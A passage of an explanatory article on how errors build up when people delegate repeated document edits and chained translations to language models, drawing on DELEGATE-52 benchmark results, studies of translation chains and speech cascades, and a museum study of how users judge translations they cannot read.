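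But a repair needs something to compare the document with. If the tenant's file gives the repairman's time in two places and only one is wrong, the tenant or the model may notice the conflict. If the file has 4:30 throughout and the German message is gone, r is close to zero for that error, so the first formula applies.

Both formulas treat a document as either clean or faulty, so a swapped digit counts as much as a lost page. The figure would also be 67% if every edit destroyed 2% of the remaining content, but then every document would retain 67% of its content after twenty edits, whereas under the formulas two thirds of users have a perfect document. Users need different precautions in each case.

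### Twenty interactions in 52 fields of work

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, posted in April 2026 by Laban, Schnabel and Neville of Microsoft Research, uses a benchmark called DELEGATE-52 to measure how errors build up over repeated edits. It concerns people who ask a model to make a series of changes to a document and lack the time or knowledge to review each one. Laban and Neville also worked on the experiment with split instructions.

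The benchmark covers 52 fields whose documents are plain text in a standard format, including accounting, recipes, subtitles, sheet music, crystallography and Python programming. The team collected 310 real documents, about six per field, mostly between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens long. (Tokens are the pieces of text that models process, on average a little shorter than an English word.) Each document usually comes with five to ten editing tasks.

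Checking thousands of edits would normally require an expert to write a correct answer for each. The researchers avoided this by adapting back-translation, using only edits that a second instruction can undo. For example, the model splits the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation, into separate files by category of expense. In a new session, it receives those files and merges them into one ledger in date order. If it has done both tasks properly, the result has the same content as the original.

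In symbols, a model M turns the original document s into an edited document t, and then turns t into a reconstruction ŝ:

t = M(s; forward instruction), ŝ = M(t; backward instruction), score = sim(s, ŝ).

The function sim returns 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for a complete loss, and the paper reports these scores on a scale of 0 to 100. Each field has its own version of the function. For recipes, a program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, which make up 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score, but writing it as 0.2 kilograms or reordering the ingredients does not.

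Ten of these round trips run in sequence, for a total of 20 interactions. Each trip starts from the result of the last, so the model never sees the original again. At every step it gets the current files, one instruction and 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of distractor files, which are on a related subject but irrelevant to the task. Most documents have fewer than ten editing tasks, so the tasks eventually repeat in a different order.

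A model could get a perfect score by returning the document unchanged every time. To check for this, the team had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 edits by whether the model had tried to follow the instruction. The models attempted all or part of the instruction in 93.8% of cases, and only part of it in 16.7%. Partial edits are probably easier to undo, so the scores may be slightly too high.

The team tested 19 models. The last column of the table shows what the score would be after 20 interactions if every round trip preserved the same proportion of the remaining score as the first did.

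| Model | After 2 | After 10 | After 20 | Constant-loss prediction for 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 56 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 0 |

On average, the three strongest models lost a quarter of the content, and the full set of 19 lost half. The losses slowed over time, so assuming a constant rate overestimates later losses. A good early score did not guarantee a good final one. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5 and 91.1 after two interactions, but ended at 48.3 and 64.1.

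Results also varied widely between fields. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it still scores at least 98 after 20 interactions. In Python, 17 of the 19 models reached that level. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached it in 11 of the 52 fields. So someone who has seen a chatbot handle code well has little reason to expect the same with a recipe or a set of accounts.

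### Longer documents, extra files and more edits

To isolate the effect of length, the researchers cut documents from five fields to several sizes and gave GPT 5.4 the same edits for each size, without distractor files. On 1,000-token documents, the model scored 97.3 after two interactions and 91.4 after 20. On 10,000-token documents, it scored 90.1 after two and 59.9 after 20. The gap between short and long documents grew from about 7 points to more than 30.

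The gap between short and long documents could widen even without the snowball effect the paper describes. If each document kept losing content at the rate of its first round trip, the gap would be about 40 points by the end. Length seems to raise the loss at each step, and the losses add up over repeated edits. Either way, it is much safer for the tenant to have a chatbot edit a page of notes than a file that has grown for two years.

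Distractor files, which are irrelevant to the task, did much more harm over many interactions than a quick trial would have shown. Without them, GPT 5.4 scored only 0.4 points higher after two interactions, but 6.3 points higher after 20, at 77.8. The other three models tested also scored between 3 and 8 points higher without the extra files by the end.

In a longer test, four models went through 100 interactions. GPT 5.4's score fell from 72.9 after 20 interactions to 58.7 after 100, and GPT 4.1's fell from 49.3 to 33.3. Over that stretch, both lost far less per step than at the beginning, but neither settled at a stable level as the formula with repair would predict. The paper's figures do show a hint of repair. Gemini 3.1 Pro's losses over 20 interactions add up to 22.2 points per run, but its final score was only 19.1 points below perfect, so some round trips must have raised the score.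 The paper doesn't examine whether the model restored lost content or only fixed formatting that the scoring program had misread.

The variety of edits had a larger effect than anything else the researchers varied, except length. When GPT 5.4 repeated the same edit ten times, it ended with a score of 87.1. When it made different edits to the same documents, it ended with 66.9. Three other models showed gaps of similar size. A model that handles an edit well once will often do so again, but each new kind of edit can introduce new kinds of errors.

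### A few severe failures cause most of the loss

In individual runs, most of the damage to documents happens in sudden large drops, though averages over hundreds of runs make the decline look gradual. Laban and colleagues counted a critical failure whenever a document lost at least 10 points in one round trip. These failures accounted for 81% of GPT 5.4's total loss, 86% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's and more than 90% of the loss in several weaker models. The other round trips left documents almost unharmed.

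Hardly any document therefore scored close to Gemini's average of 80.9. By the end, 38.1% of its runs had at least one critical failure, and those runs lost an average of about 50 points to such failures. Smaller losses totaled about three points per run. Most users would have ended up with a nearly intact document, but a large minority would have had one that was missing around half its content.

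Stronger models had fewer critical failures and had them later. They were not much better at avoiding small errors, according to the researchers.

The simple formula can be tested against these counts. After the first round trip, critical failures had occurred in 6.5% of Gemini's runs. If the risk stayed constant, the share after ten round trips would be 1 − 0.935¹⁰, or 49%. Gemini's actual share was lower. Claude 4.6 Opus started with a higher risk, and its share fell even further below the formula's prediction.

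| Interactions | Gemini 3.1 Pro, observed | Gemini, constant risk | Claude 4.6 Opus, observed | Claude, constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.5% | 6.5% | 13.7% | 13.7% |
| 6 | 16.4% | 18.3% | 27.0% | 35.7% |
| 12 | 32.1% | 33.2% | 43.9% | 58.7% |
| 20 | 38.1% | 48.9% | 49.7% | 77.1% |

Uneven difficulty can produce this pattern without any improvement in the model. Suppose half of all documents have a 13% risk of critical failure in each round trip and the other half have none. The average risk in the first round trip is 6.5%, the same as Gemini's. Only the vulnerable documents fail, so safe ones make up a growing share of those that remain, and the rate of new failures drops. After ten round trips, 75% of the vulnerable documents have failed, which is 38% of all documents and almost exactly Gemini's result.

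The two groups are invented, and real documents presumably cover a range of risks, but there is good evidence that difficulty varies. In separate tests of single round trips, GPT 5.2 averaged 97.3 on science and engineering documents and 89.9 on everyday ones. It did better with repetitive, numerical text than with ordinary prose. Edits that needed only one kind of operation, such as sorting, averaged 94.0, while those that combined five kinds averaged 82.6.

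Repeated tasks probably also explain part of the slowdown. The benchmark has 2,125 editing tasks for 310 documents, or about seven each, so in a typical run the tasks begin to repeat after 14 interactions. Gemini's failures followed the constant rate closely up to the twelfth interaction and fell clearly behind it only after that. Claude's had fallen behind by the sixth, before any task had repeated, so repetition can't be the only cause. Still, someone who keeps asking for new kinds of changes may see less of a slowdown than these figures show.

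It is less clear how often one failure led to another. In the worst-scoring round trips, GPT 5.4 judged 8% of the edits to be impossible because earlier errors had removed or garbled the material they needed. For example, a model can't split a ledger by category once the categories are gone. The table above can't show how common such failures are, because it counts a run from its first critical failure onwards and ignores any later ones. Much of the damage in DELEGATE-52 may be an accumulation of unrelated failures.

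### Why steady losses would be easier to live with

Early edits give users less warning of rare failures than of steady damage. If a model damaged 2% of a document at every step, a user who compared two versions carefully would soon notice. The user could then estimate the damage from ten edits and decide whether to accept it or go back to a clean copy after every fifth edit. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the first ten interactions passed without a critical failure in 73% of the runs, so a user who had checked them all would have had good reason to relax. But about one in six of those runs had a critical failure in the next ten interactions.

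Small samples are generally a poor guide to rare events. A model that fails in 14% of round trips has about a one in twenty chance of completing 20 in a row without a failure. Few people would check 20 round trips before deciding to trust a chatbot, and even fewer would keep checking after that. Spot checks can also catch errors too late. A user who looks at every fourth version will eventually see the damage if it stays in the document, but may have acted on a bad version by then and won't know which edit to undo.

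Some kinds of damage are also harder to notice than others. A ledger missing 40 of its 200 entries looks short, but one with 40 entries under the wrong category still looks complete. Missing content made up 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, which were among the weakest models. For the two Claude 4.6 models, it made up only 22% to 27%, and the rest was content that was still there but wrong. The researchers could calculate these shares for 38 of the 52 fields.

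Asking a chatbot whether two versions of a document match is not a reliable way to catch errors. The researchers had GPT 5.4 rate how similar pairs of documents were in meaning. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.63 with the scores from the researchers' own programs over all pairs, but only 0.47 over the harder pairs, where both versions were of similar length. Language models tended to rate the pairs too highly because damaged documents often looked much like the originals. This was the best of the general methods tested, but it accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in scores for the harder pairs.

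A person who knows the material can often spot large failures at a glance. An accountant may well notice a ledger with scrambled categories. The tenant can recognise a missing month of rent payments in the English notes, but not a missing paragraph in a German letter.

### Did the researchers give the models the wrong tools?

Laban and colleagues gave four models tools to read, write and delete files and run Python programs. All four did worse with the tools than when they wrote out the whole document in a reply. GPT 5.4 ended at 68.3 with tools and 71.5 without, and GPT 4.1 at 40.4 with tools and 49.5 without. The average drop was six points, even though editing with tools ought to protect the parts that nobody asked to change, and a model with tools could leave the distractor files unopened.

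Programmers soon objected to the DELEGATE-52 set-up. In the Hacker News discussion *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, Simon Willison argued that reading a file and writing it back is "just round-tripping with an extra step". Coding tools usually include a command that replaces one passage and leaves the rest of the file alone, but DELEGATE-52 had none. Willison acknowledged that the models could have written a Python program to do the same job, and the instructions allowed this. But the models mostly wrote the files out themselves. GPT 5.4 relied on code alone in only 45% of its edits, and GPT 4.1 in 10%.

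The paper describes its set-up as basic, but argues that the tasks can't be reduced to a short program because they require a model to understand the text as well as rearrange it. A replacement command would help a great deal with updating a phone number, but little with splitting a ledger into categories, where almost every line has to move.

Other participants in the Hacker News discussion doubted that replacement commands improve accuracy. One, who builds coding tools, thought the commands mainly save time and money, and that current models rewrite whole files about as well. Another reported that code comments still disappear when a coding tool moves a function from one file to another. These are personal impressions, but they come from people who work with such tools.

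Firmer evidence shows that tools can make a large difference. *Cassette-Editor* (2026) compared a full set of editing tools with a basic set on 31 requests for changes to media timelines, each tried three times. The model met the request in 92 of 93 trials with the full set and in 48 with the basic set. It also used fewer write operations with the full set, 1.3 per trial against 4.5. Timelines are more orderly than letters, so the result may not carry over to text, but it shows that a model can score poorly with basic tools and still do well with better ones.

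Even with better tools, models still do worse on longer editing tasks. *DocOps* (2026) tested several combinations of models and tool set-ups on 210 editing tasks with office-style documents in their original formats. Performance fell substantially when the model had to track more steps and how they depended on each other. Common failures included losing track of the document's overall state and not checking whether the result meant what it should.

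Writing back a whole file can also do damage when the model makes no mistake in the text. *RevGuard* (2026) describes an agent asked to change a paper's title. After the agent reads the file, one of the paper's authors changes another part of it. The agent then saves its older copy with the new title, overwriting the author's changes. The title is right and the document is well formed, so nothing signals an error. *RevGuard* proposes fixing in advance which parts of the document an edit may change and having software enforce that limit.

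Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a reply to the public debate, describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with a simplified set-up. It adds that commercial systems can reduce the losses with repeated checks, specialised tools and human oversight. That is plausible, but the reply contains no measurements of how much these systems reduce them.

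Danjou makes a related suggestion for software developers in *The Hidden Corruption Tax of AI Delegation*, which is to check the models' work with the automatic tests programmers already run whenever a program changes, instead of going back to writing everything by hand. This fits the good results in Python, where a broken program often fails to run. The tenant has no comparable test for a file of notes, let alone a letter in German. Another participant on Hacker News objected that most people who use chatbots at work have never heard of a tool set-up. They paste in a document and ask for a new version, which is close to what the main experiment tested.

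### How far the scores apply to ordinary work

The benchmark scores edits by using round trips, such as splitting a ledger into categories and merging it again, or converting it to euros and back. People don't normally do this in their work. Each round trip combines two edits, so you can't tell from a low score which one went wrong. A high score doesn't mean the first edit was good, since a careless change can be easy to reverse. The benchmark measures whether content survives, but it doesn't measure whether the user gets what they asked for.

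The artificial design lowers the scores in some ways and raises them in others. Many of the edits reorganise an entire document, which is harder than adding a rent payment, so the tenant's weekly updates should do less damage than 20 interactions in DELEGATE-52. On the other hand, the test is easier because the instructions are complete and precise, the simulated user never changes course, and the documents are only a few pages long. Every edit must also be reversible, which excludes common requests such as summaries and changes of style, where the loss of content can't be measured exactly. Laban and colleagues caution readers to interpret the absolute scores with the experimental setting in mind. The pattern of rare, large failures is probably more general than the 25% figure, since it appeared in all 19 models.

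Another gap is that no one has put human editors through the same 20 tasks for comparison. Some programmers on Hacker News argued that a person who had to read a document and then type it all out again would do worse than the models. They may be right, but people normally change only the lines that need changing, so their mistakes tend to stay near the edit.

The scores are also going out of date quickly. Among OpenAI's models, the score after 20 interactions rose from 14.7 for the November 2024 version of GPT 4o to 71.5 for GPT 5.4, released 16 months later. Much stronger models have appeared since, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, two of the leading models at the end of 2026. Nobody seems to have published DELEGATE-52 results for these two, which may well score far higher. The closest recent evidence comes from *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong,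 2026), which tested both and four other models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, but the test did not measure how well the models preserve documents over repeated edits.

If p, the chance that an edit introduces an error, falls from 0.02 to 0.002, the chance of an error-free document after 20 edits rises from 67% to 96%. But people tend to give better models longer jobs, and after 200 edits at the lower rate, the chance is back down to 67%.

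## How a translation error travels through a chain of tasks

Suppose the landlord writes "Die Nachbarin hat den Schlüssel", which specifies that the neighbour with the key is a woman. The tenant gets an English translation from a chatbot, "The neighbour has the key", then pastes it into a new chat and asks for a Spanish version for a flatmate. The result is "El vecino tiene la llave", and the flatmate goes looking for a man. Each translation is acceptable for the text it started from, but the error arises because the English word doesn't show whether the neighbour is a man or a woman, and the second chat didn't include the German.

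Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, give a general rule for chains in which each step receives only the previous output. Let X and Y be probability distributions over sentences, and let P contain the probabilities with which a model turns each sentence into each other one. Then

D(XP ‖ YP) ≤ D(X ‖ Y),

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ. Two messages can become harder to tell apart as they pass through a step, but never easier. Once a message about a male neighbour and a message about a female one have both become "The neighbour has the key", no later step can separate them. The model can only guess.

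### What one mistranslation does to the next task

Many mistranslations don't harm the task that follows. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, the May 2026 study of translated exam questions, estimated the average harm. The translation service DeepL had translated the questions from English into 20 European languages. Eight models answered them in English and in translation, and four other models marked the translation errors.

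Models were 6 to 8 percentage points less likely to answer a question correctly when its translation contained at least one error. This estimate adjusts for differences between languages, tests and models, for flaws in the English original, and for whether the model had solved the question in English. Among questions that a model had solved in English, the gap was 6 to 11 points. GPT-5.2 found errors in the translations behind 63% of the answers, so the loss averaged over all answers was roughly 4 points. These are correlations, and some questions may be hard both to translate and to answer.

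The averages combine trivial errors with ones that make a question unanswerable. In the French medical question mentioned earlier, the 14-year-old boy is first called "il" ("he") and later "cette patiente" (a female patient). Breast growth in a boy suggests gynecomastia, a condition that needs an explanation, while in a girl of that age it is normal development. A model that relies on the later words can therefore reason correctly and still give the wrong diagnosis.

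In another French question, the period from 600 to 1450 C.E. became 600 to 1450 B.C.E. In a Slovenian one, two answer options became identical, so no reader could choose between them. The tenant's repair time is closer to these cases than to the average, because the calendar entry and the reply both depend on the detail that is wrong.

### Translating a question into English and the answer back

Many models reason better in English than in other languages. Some systems therefore translate a user's question into English, work out the answer in English, and translate the answer back. Mazumder, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context*, examined what happens at the last step. In the standard arrangement, the chain is

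original question → English question → English reasoning and answer → final answer,

and the last step receives only the English answer. The researchers compared this with a version in which the last step also received the original question, the English question and the reasoning. Their examples show mistakes from three different points in the chain.

| Source of the mistake | User's question | Last step with the English answer only | Last step with everything |
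|---|---|---|---|
| Final translation | In Malay: what do Malays usually eat first when they break the Ramadan fast? | "Tarikh" (a calendar date) | "Kurma" (the fruit) |
| English reasoning | In Portuguese: what is the main ingredient of chanfana? | Lamb | Goat |
| First translation | In Chinese: which break more easily, sugar figures or clay ones? | Clay figures | Sugar figures |

In the Malay case, the English answer, "Dates", was correct but ambiguous. Even a better translator couldn't tell from that one word which meaning was right. In the Portuguese case, the model, reasoning in English, placed the dish in Spain and chose lamb. The answer was therefore already wrong before the last step, which translated "lamb" accurately.

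Mazumder and colleagues tested both versions on ten question sets in a total of 285 languages, using Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini. Across the 30 combinations of model and question set, the extra context clearly helped in 18, clearly hurt in two and made no clear difference in ten.

The researchers scored answers to open-ended questions with chrF, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how much an answer's short character sequences overlap with those of a reference answer. With context, Llama's scores rose by 1.3 to 4.7 points, Mistral's by 0.8 to 2.3, and GPT-4o-mini's by 0 to 1.7. These gains are small on a 100-point scale, but the scores were low to begin with. On Aya, the test that depends most on cultural knowledge, Llama's score rose from 9.6 to 14.3, close to GPT-4o-mini's 14.7 in the standard chain. GPT-5.4-mini also compared 300 pairs of answers. It chose the version with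 context in 36% of them and the standard version in 16%, and rated the rest as ties.

Most of the benefit came from the original question. In two of the four open-ended tests for Llama and three of the four for Mistral, adding only that question to the English answer worked better than adding everything. Adding only the English reasoning helped little and sometimes did harm. This makes sense because the reasoning comes after the first translation and may support a conclusion based on a mistranslated question.

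However, the version with context differs from the standard one in more than the information available to the model. In the open-ended tests, the standard instruction is to translate a sentence, while the other is to answer the question in the cultural context of the language. For multiple-choice and maths questions, the standard chain has no final model step, so the version with context gives the model a second attempt at the problem. Llama's gain of 9.4 points on one maths test may come more from that second attempt than from the original wording.

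Weaker models also had more mistakes to repair. GPT-5.4-mini rated 65% of GPT-4o-mini's English translations of the questions as faithful, compared with 40% of Llama's and 27% of Mistral's. GPT-4o-mini gained less from the context, and on one multiple-choice test it lost 3.7 points. Today's leading models make fewer of these mistakes, so they would probably gain less on average. But even a better model can't determine what "Dates" means when the question is missing.

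For the tenant, this means including the landlord's German message when asking for a reply, even if they already have a good English translation. If the message is still in the chat, they don't need to paste it again.

### Mistakes in the reasoning before a translation

Some models write out their reasoning before they translate, which adds a step to the chain. Bao and Carpuat looked for mistakes in this reasoning in *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?* (April 2026). They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B, translate 100 English sentences into each of seven languages. GPT-5.2 then checked every sentence of the reasoning five times against the English source, the rest of the reasoning and the final translation. An error counted only if at least three checks found it and the translating model did not correct it later in its reasoning.

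GPT-5.2 found at least one lasting error in 73% of Qwen's translations and 80% of Ministral's, with an average of three or more per translation. For example, when translating a chick's "down" into Spanish, Qwen chose "plumilla" (a pen nib) instead of "plumón" (soft feathers) in its reasoning, then used the wrong word in its translation.

Bilingual specialists checked some of Qwen's results, three for each language. Their judgements differed sharply between Urdu and Spanish.

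| | Urdu | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Translations with no major error | 0 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Reported reasoning errors that the specialists confirmed | 176 of 189 | 29 of 58 |
| Share of these errors visible in the translation (including borderline cases) | 41% | 84% |

GPT-5.2 was often too strict with the Spanish reasoning, flagging reasonable word choices or applying grammar rules that native speakers don't follow. The 73% and 80% figures are therefore probably too high, at least for languages the models handle well. Most of the real errors in Spanish reached the translation, but only five of the 30 translations had a major error. The other errors must have been minor or concentrated in a few sentences.

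Bao and Carpuat next tested whether correcting the reasoning would correct the translation. They edited the reasoning, gave it back to the model with the English sentence, and asked for a new translation. Deleting the mistaken step or marking it as uncertain removed fewer than 7% of Qwen's errors and 41% to 60% of Ministral's. Deleting the mistake and having the model redo the rest of its reasoning removed 50% to 63% of Qwen's errors, but often made the translation worse overall. The most effective method gave the model new reasoning based on a correct human translation, but a user who already has one has little need for this method.

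The results for Qwen suggest that a mistake can appear in both the reasoning and the translation without the reasoning causing the translation error. The English sentence was in the input throughout, so the model could have misread it the same way twice. Keeping the source available protects against losing information along the chain, but it doesn't help if the model can't interpret the source correctly.

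### When the chain starts with speech

Speech translation often uses one system to transcribe the recording and another to translate the transcript. A mistake in the transcript can affect every later step. *VākQA* (2026), a test with spoken questions in Telugu, a language of southern India, includes a question about ringworm. The speech recogniser mistook the word for another that sounds similar. The model had correctly answered "fungus" when given the correct text, but it answered "heat" when given the faulty transcript.

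Using transcripts from that recogniser instead of the correct text made answers worse for 11.9% of questions and better for 4.8%. The full chain with translation did worse. Average scores were 3.63 with the correct Telugu text, 2.74 when a translation system processed that text first, and between 2.44 and 2.80 when both recognition and translation were automatic. Most of the loss seems to come from translation, because the best fully automatic chain scored slightly higher than the chain that translated the correct text. *VākQA* presents the loss as errors compounding from stage to stage.

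Another way to avoid transcript errors is to use a model that processes the sound directly. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) found that such a model did better on noisy Korean questions than a chain with a similar language model. It also found that a seemingly minor transcript error can make the whole task fail.

For translation, though, *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) found that two-step chains were still the most reliable overall, although the most recent speech models matched or beat them in some settings. It compared 12 two-step chains with four direct translation systems and six language models that accept speech, using 16 test collections and 13 language pairs. The test conditions included noise, accents and hesitant speech. All the models had fewer than 32 billion parameters, so the result may not hold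 for the largest commercial systems.

A chain can perform better even though its transcript discards tone of voice, because developers can train each part on large amounts of suitable data. Speakers can also read the transcript in their own language, so they may notice a misheard word before it reaches the translation.

### A hundred round trips

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times, each time starting from the latest English version. They used two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, six languages besides English, and 450 texts of 100 to 200 words from book summaries, film scripts and news. Llama's versions of one news story, translated repeatedly into Thai and back, changed as follows.

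| Round | What happens in the story | What the 50,000 refers to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A lorry driver gets a fine after slabs fall off the lorry and write off a passing car | The car's value, in pounds |
| 2 | The driver gets a fine after one slab falls and damages the car | The car's maximum value, in pounds |
| 10 | A bus gets a fine after a rock falls off it and cars swerve off the road | The fine, in dollars |
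| 50 | A bus receives compensation after a rock hits it and causes an explosion | The compensation, in dollars |
| 100 | A small car receives compensation after a rock hits it and causes an explosion | The compensation, in dollars |

The number remains through all 100 rounds, but its meaning changes twice. Someone who checked only for the number would miss both changes.

The researchers measured the loss of facts with FActScore, which splits a text into small factual claims and calculates the share that a trusted text supports. The trusted text was the original, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged whether it supported each claim. The table shows how fast the score fell, on average, for the news articles.

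| Other language | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| German | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| Dutch | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| Vietnamese | 0.008 | 0.027 |
| Chinese | 0.011 | 0.024 |
| Thai | 0.018 | 0.038 |

These rates are useful for comparing languages, but they can't be the loss in each of the 100 rounds, because a score that starts at 1 and falls by 0.038 per round would reach zero before round 30. Thai did worst with both models, and the three languages closest to English did best. Those three are also common in training data, so the experiment can't show whether similarity to English or the amount of training matters more. Vietnamese lost facts faster than German even though both use the Latin alphabet, so a shared script isn't the only factor.

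The same paper provides the closest evidence on translation through a third language. In some chains, each round went from English through both French and Thai and back to English, with either Llama or Mistral chosen at random for each translation. After ten rounds, the original supported only about 6% of the claims. Mohamed and colleagues conclude that using more languages increases distortion.

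The numbers only weakly support that conclusion. With the same two models, the score fell at a rate of 0.035 with Thai alone, 0.036 with Thai and French, and 0.038 with Chinese and German added, each with an uncertainty of about 0.02. Passing through one difficult language seems to matter more than the number of languages.

In smaller tests with Llama on 30 news articles, a stricter instruction not to add, omit or change any details reduced the loss. So did a lower temperature, which makes the output less random. With French at almost zero temperature, the factual score dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed level, whereas at a temperature of 1.0 it kept falling.

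The later study by Geng and colleagues helps explain why. If a model always chooses the most likely next word, it soon returns to an earlier sentence and repeats itself from then on. In a test where models reworded sentences, Qwen2.5 7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". When word choice was more random, GPT-4o-mini was still producing new wordings after 450 rounds for between 66% and 76% of the starting sentences. When text was repeatedly translated into another language and back, Google Translate's output varied much less than GPT-4o-mini's. But Geng and colleagues counted different sentences rather than lost facts, and a text that no longer changes may still contain a mistake.

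*Evaluating Language Translation Models by Playing Telephone* (2025) notes that some sentences degrade quickly whichever system translates them, and that some rounds of translation are harder because of the model or language involved.

Hardly anyone translates a text back and forth 100 times, and the models in the main experiment were small even by 2025 standards. After two rounds, the lorry story was still mostly right. When the tenant and the landlord write to each other, they also add new sentences instead of retranslating old ones, and either can repeat a fact in its original form.

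### When a text arrives in pieces

Translation on its own seems less exposed to cascading errors than most tasks. In the small test mentioned earlier, splitting a German document across turns did not lower the scores. Laban and colleagues suggest that models are most likely to get lost when a task calls for new text, has several requirements, and has an answer that can't be divided into parts. A translation can usually be done in parts.

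Models also translate well when the instruction is badly written. In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025) added errors to the instructions given to six models but left the source text unchanged. Spelling mistakes did the most damage, while the simple phrasing of a language learner made little difference. The errors mostly led models to add unwanted comments or use the wrong language, rather than translate less accurately. A model given a clumsy translation request still has the whole source text, so it doesn't have to guess at the contents as it would with a vague request for a letter.

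The advantage disappears when one part of a text determines how to translate another. If each sentence can be translated correctly on its own, a user can submit the sentences separately and in any order. If a correct translation also depends on earlier sentences, those must still be in the conversation history. If it depends on a later sentence, the model has to revise a translation it has already given.

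The last case is easy to run into. Suppose the tenant pastes in an English letter to the landlord one paragraph at a time. The first paragraph mentions that "a friend" will be staying in May, and the chatbot writes "ein Freund", a male friend. Two paragraphs later, the letter says "She will need a key." The chatbot can keep its earlier choice and write that *he* needs a key, or it can follow the new sentence and change the friend from a man to a woman halfway through the letter, like the patient in the French exam question. The only good solution is to change the first paragraph to "eine Freundin", but the tenant might not notice that correction or might already have copied the first paragraph into an email.

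A wrong term can spread through a translation. The German for a rental deposit is "Kaution", but "deposit" can also mean a down payment, which is "Anzahlung". If the chatbot chooses "Anzahlung" in the first paragraph, it makes sense to keep using it, since a reader may take two different words to mean two different payments. But this consistency also repeats the mistake and makes it look deliberate, so a German reader who might question a single odd word is more likely to accept one that appears five times.

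Nobody seems to have measured how often chatbots keep a wrong term or gender for the sake of consistency. The test by Laban and colleagues probably wouldn't reveal such errors, because one wrong noun has little effect on a BLEU score.

A translation error can also spread when the tenant asks a question whose answer depends on several parts of the lease. In the translation itself, a mistake in one sentence affects only that sentence. But if the tenant asks when to give notice, and the answer combines a start date from one clause with a notice period from another, an error in either clause makes the answer wrong. The tenant sees only the final date and can't tell which clauses it came from.

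## Why users often fail to notice the first error

A person can discover a translation error by comparing the translation with the original, which requires having the original and reading both languages. They can also notice that the wording is clumsy or that the content conflicts with something they already know. Even without knowing any German, the tenant would have become suspicious if the chatbot had said to expect the repairman at 4:30 in the morning, but a visit at 4:30 in the afternoon seems normal.

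Savoldi and colleagues note that lay users lack the source language when they want the gist of a foreign text and the target language when they write to somebody. The tenant does both in one chat, with English-only steps in between.

| Step | What the tenant could compare | Can the tenant read both? | Would it reveal the wrong time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | German message and English translation | No | Yes |
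| Summary | Translation and summary | Yes | No |
| Calendar entry | Summary and entry | Yes | No |
| German reply | Calendar entry and reply | Only the "16:30" | No |

The only comparison that would expose the mistake takes German.

Users who notice a possible problem must also judge it correctly. In *AI-Resilient Interfaces*, Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld (2024) distinguish these two steps and argue that many current tools support neither well. A British tenant who knows a little German might check the original, take "halb vier" (3:30) to mean "half four" (4:30 in British English), and feel sure that 4:30 was right.

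### A lost item in a museum

*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* provides the fullest evidence on how people decide when they can't judge a translation. It reports a 2025 experiment at Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C. Visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the museum to find something she had lost. They read four messages from her, each in Spanish with an English translation. For every message, they said whether the translation seemed correct, unclear or problematic, chose which of two pictures showed the place she described, and rated their confidence in that choice. They then learned whether they had picked the right picture.

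The first and last translations were correct, and the two in between contained errors. The researchers assigned each visitor at random to one of three kinds:

- clumsy English that still pointed to the right picture, such as "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase" for a sentence about seeing a string instrument in a display case
- a wrong meaning that made no difference to the choice
- a wrong meaning that pointed to the wrong picture, such as "Write letters and signs of many languages" for a sentence about stepping on them, where one picture showed a floor covered in characters and the other showed handwritten notes on a wall

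These errors came from having Llama 3 8B, ChatGPT and GPT-4 translate short Spanish sentences, some with words misspelled or deleted to provoke mistakes. English and Spanish speakers recruited online then checked that each text led readers to the intended picture.

Of the 452 visitors in the analysis, 36 said they knew Spanish well, 353 said they knew some and 63 said they knew none. Those who knew it well recognised all three kinds of error, and flawed translations did not lead them to make worse choices. Those who knew some recognised the clumsy English but not the wrong meanings. Those who knew none recognised none of the errors, not even the clumsy English, which English speakers had detected in the preliminary checks. But there were only about 20 visitors with no Spanish for each kind of error, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest ability to spot them.

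People's choice of picture showed how far they relied on the translation. In the study's statistical model, a misleading error cut the odds of choosing correctly to about a ninth of what they were with a correct translation. Somebody who would otherwise be right nine times out of ten would be right about half the time. The visitors harmed were those who knew little or no Spanish.

Those visitors were less confident than fluent Spanish speakers throughout, but the kind of error made no significant difference to anyone's confidence. The researchers conclude that people without good Spanish relied on bad translations because they didn't know what else to do, not because they were convinced. The task encouraged this, since it offered two pictures and no way to ask the writer what she meant, whereas the tenant could send the landlord a question.

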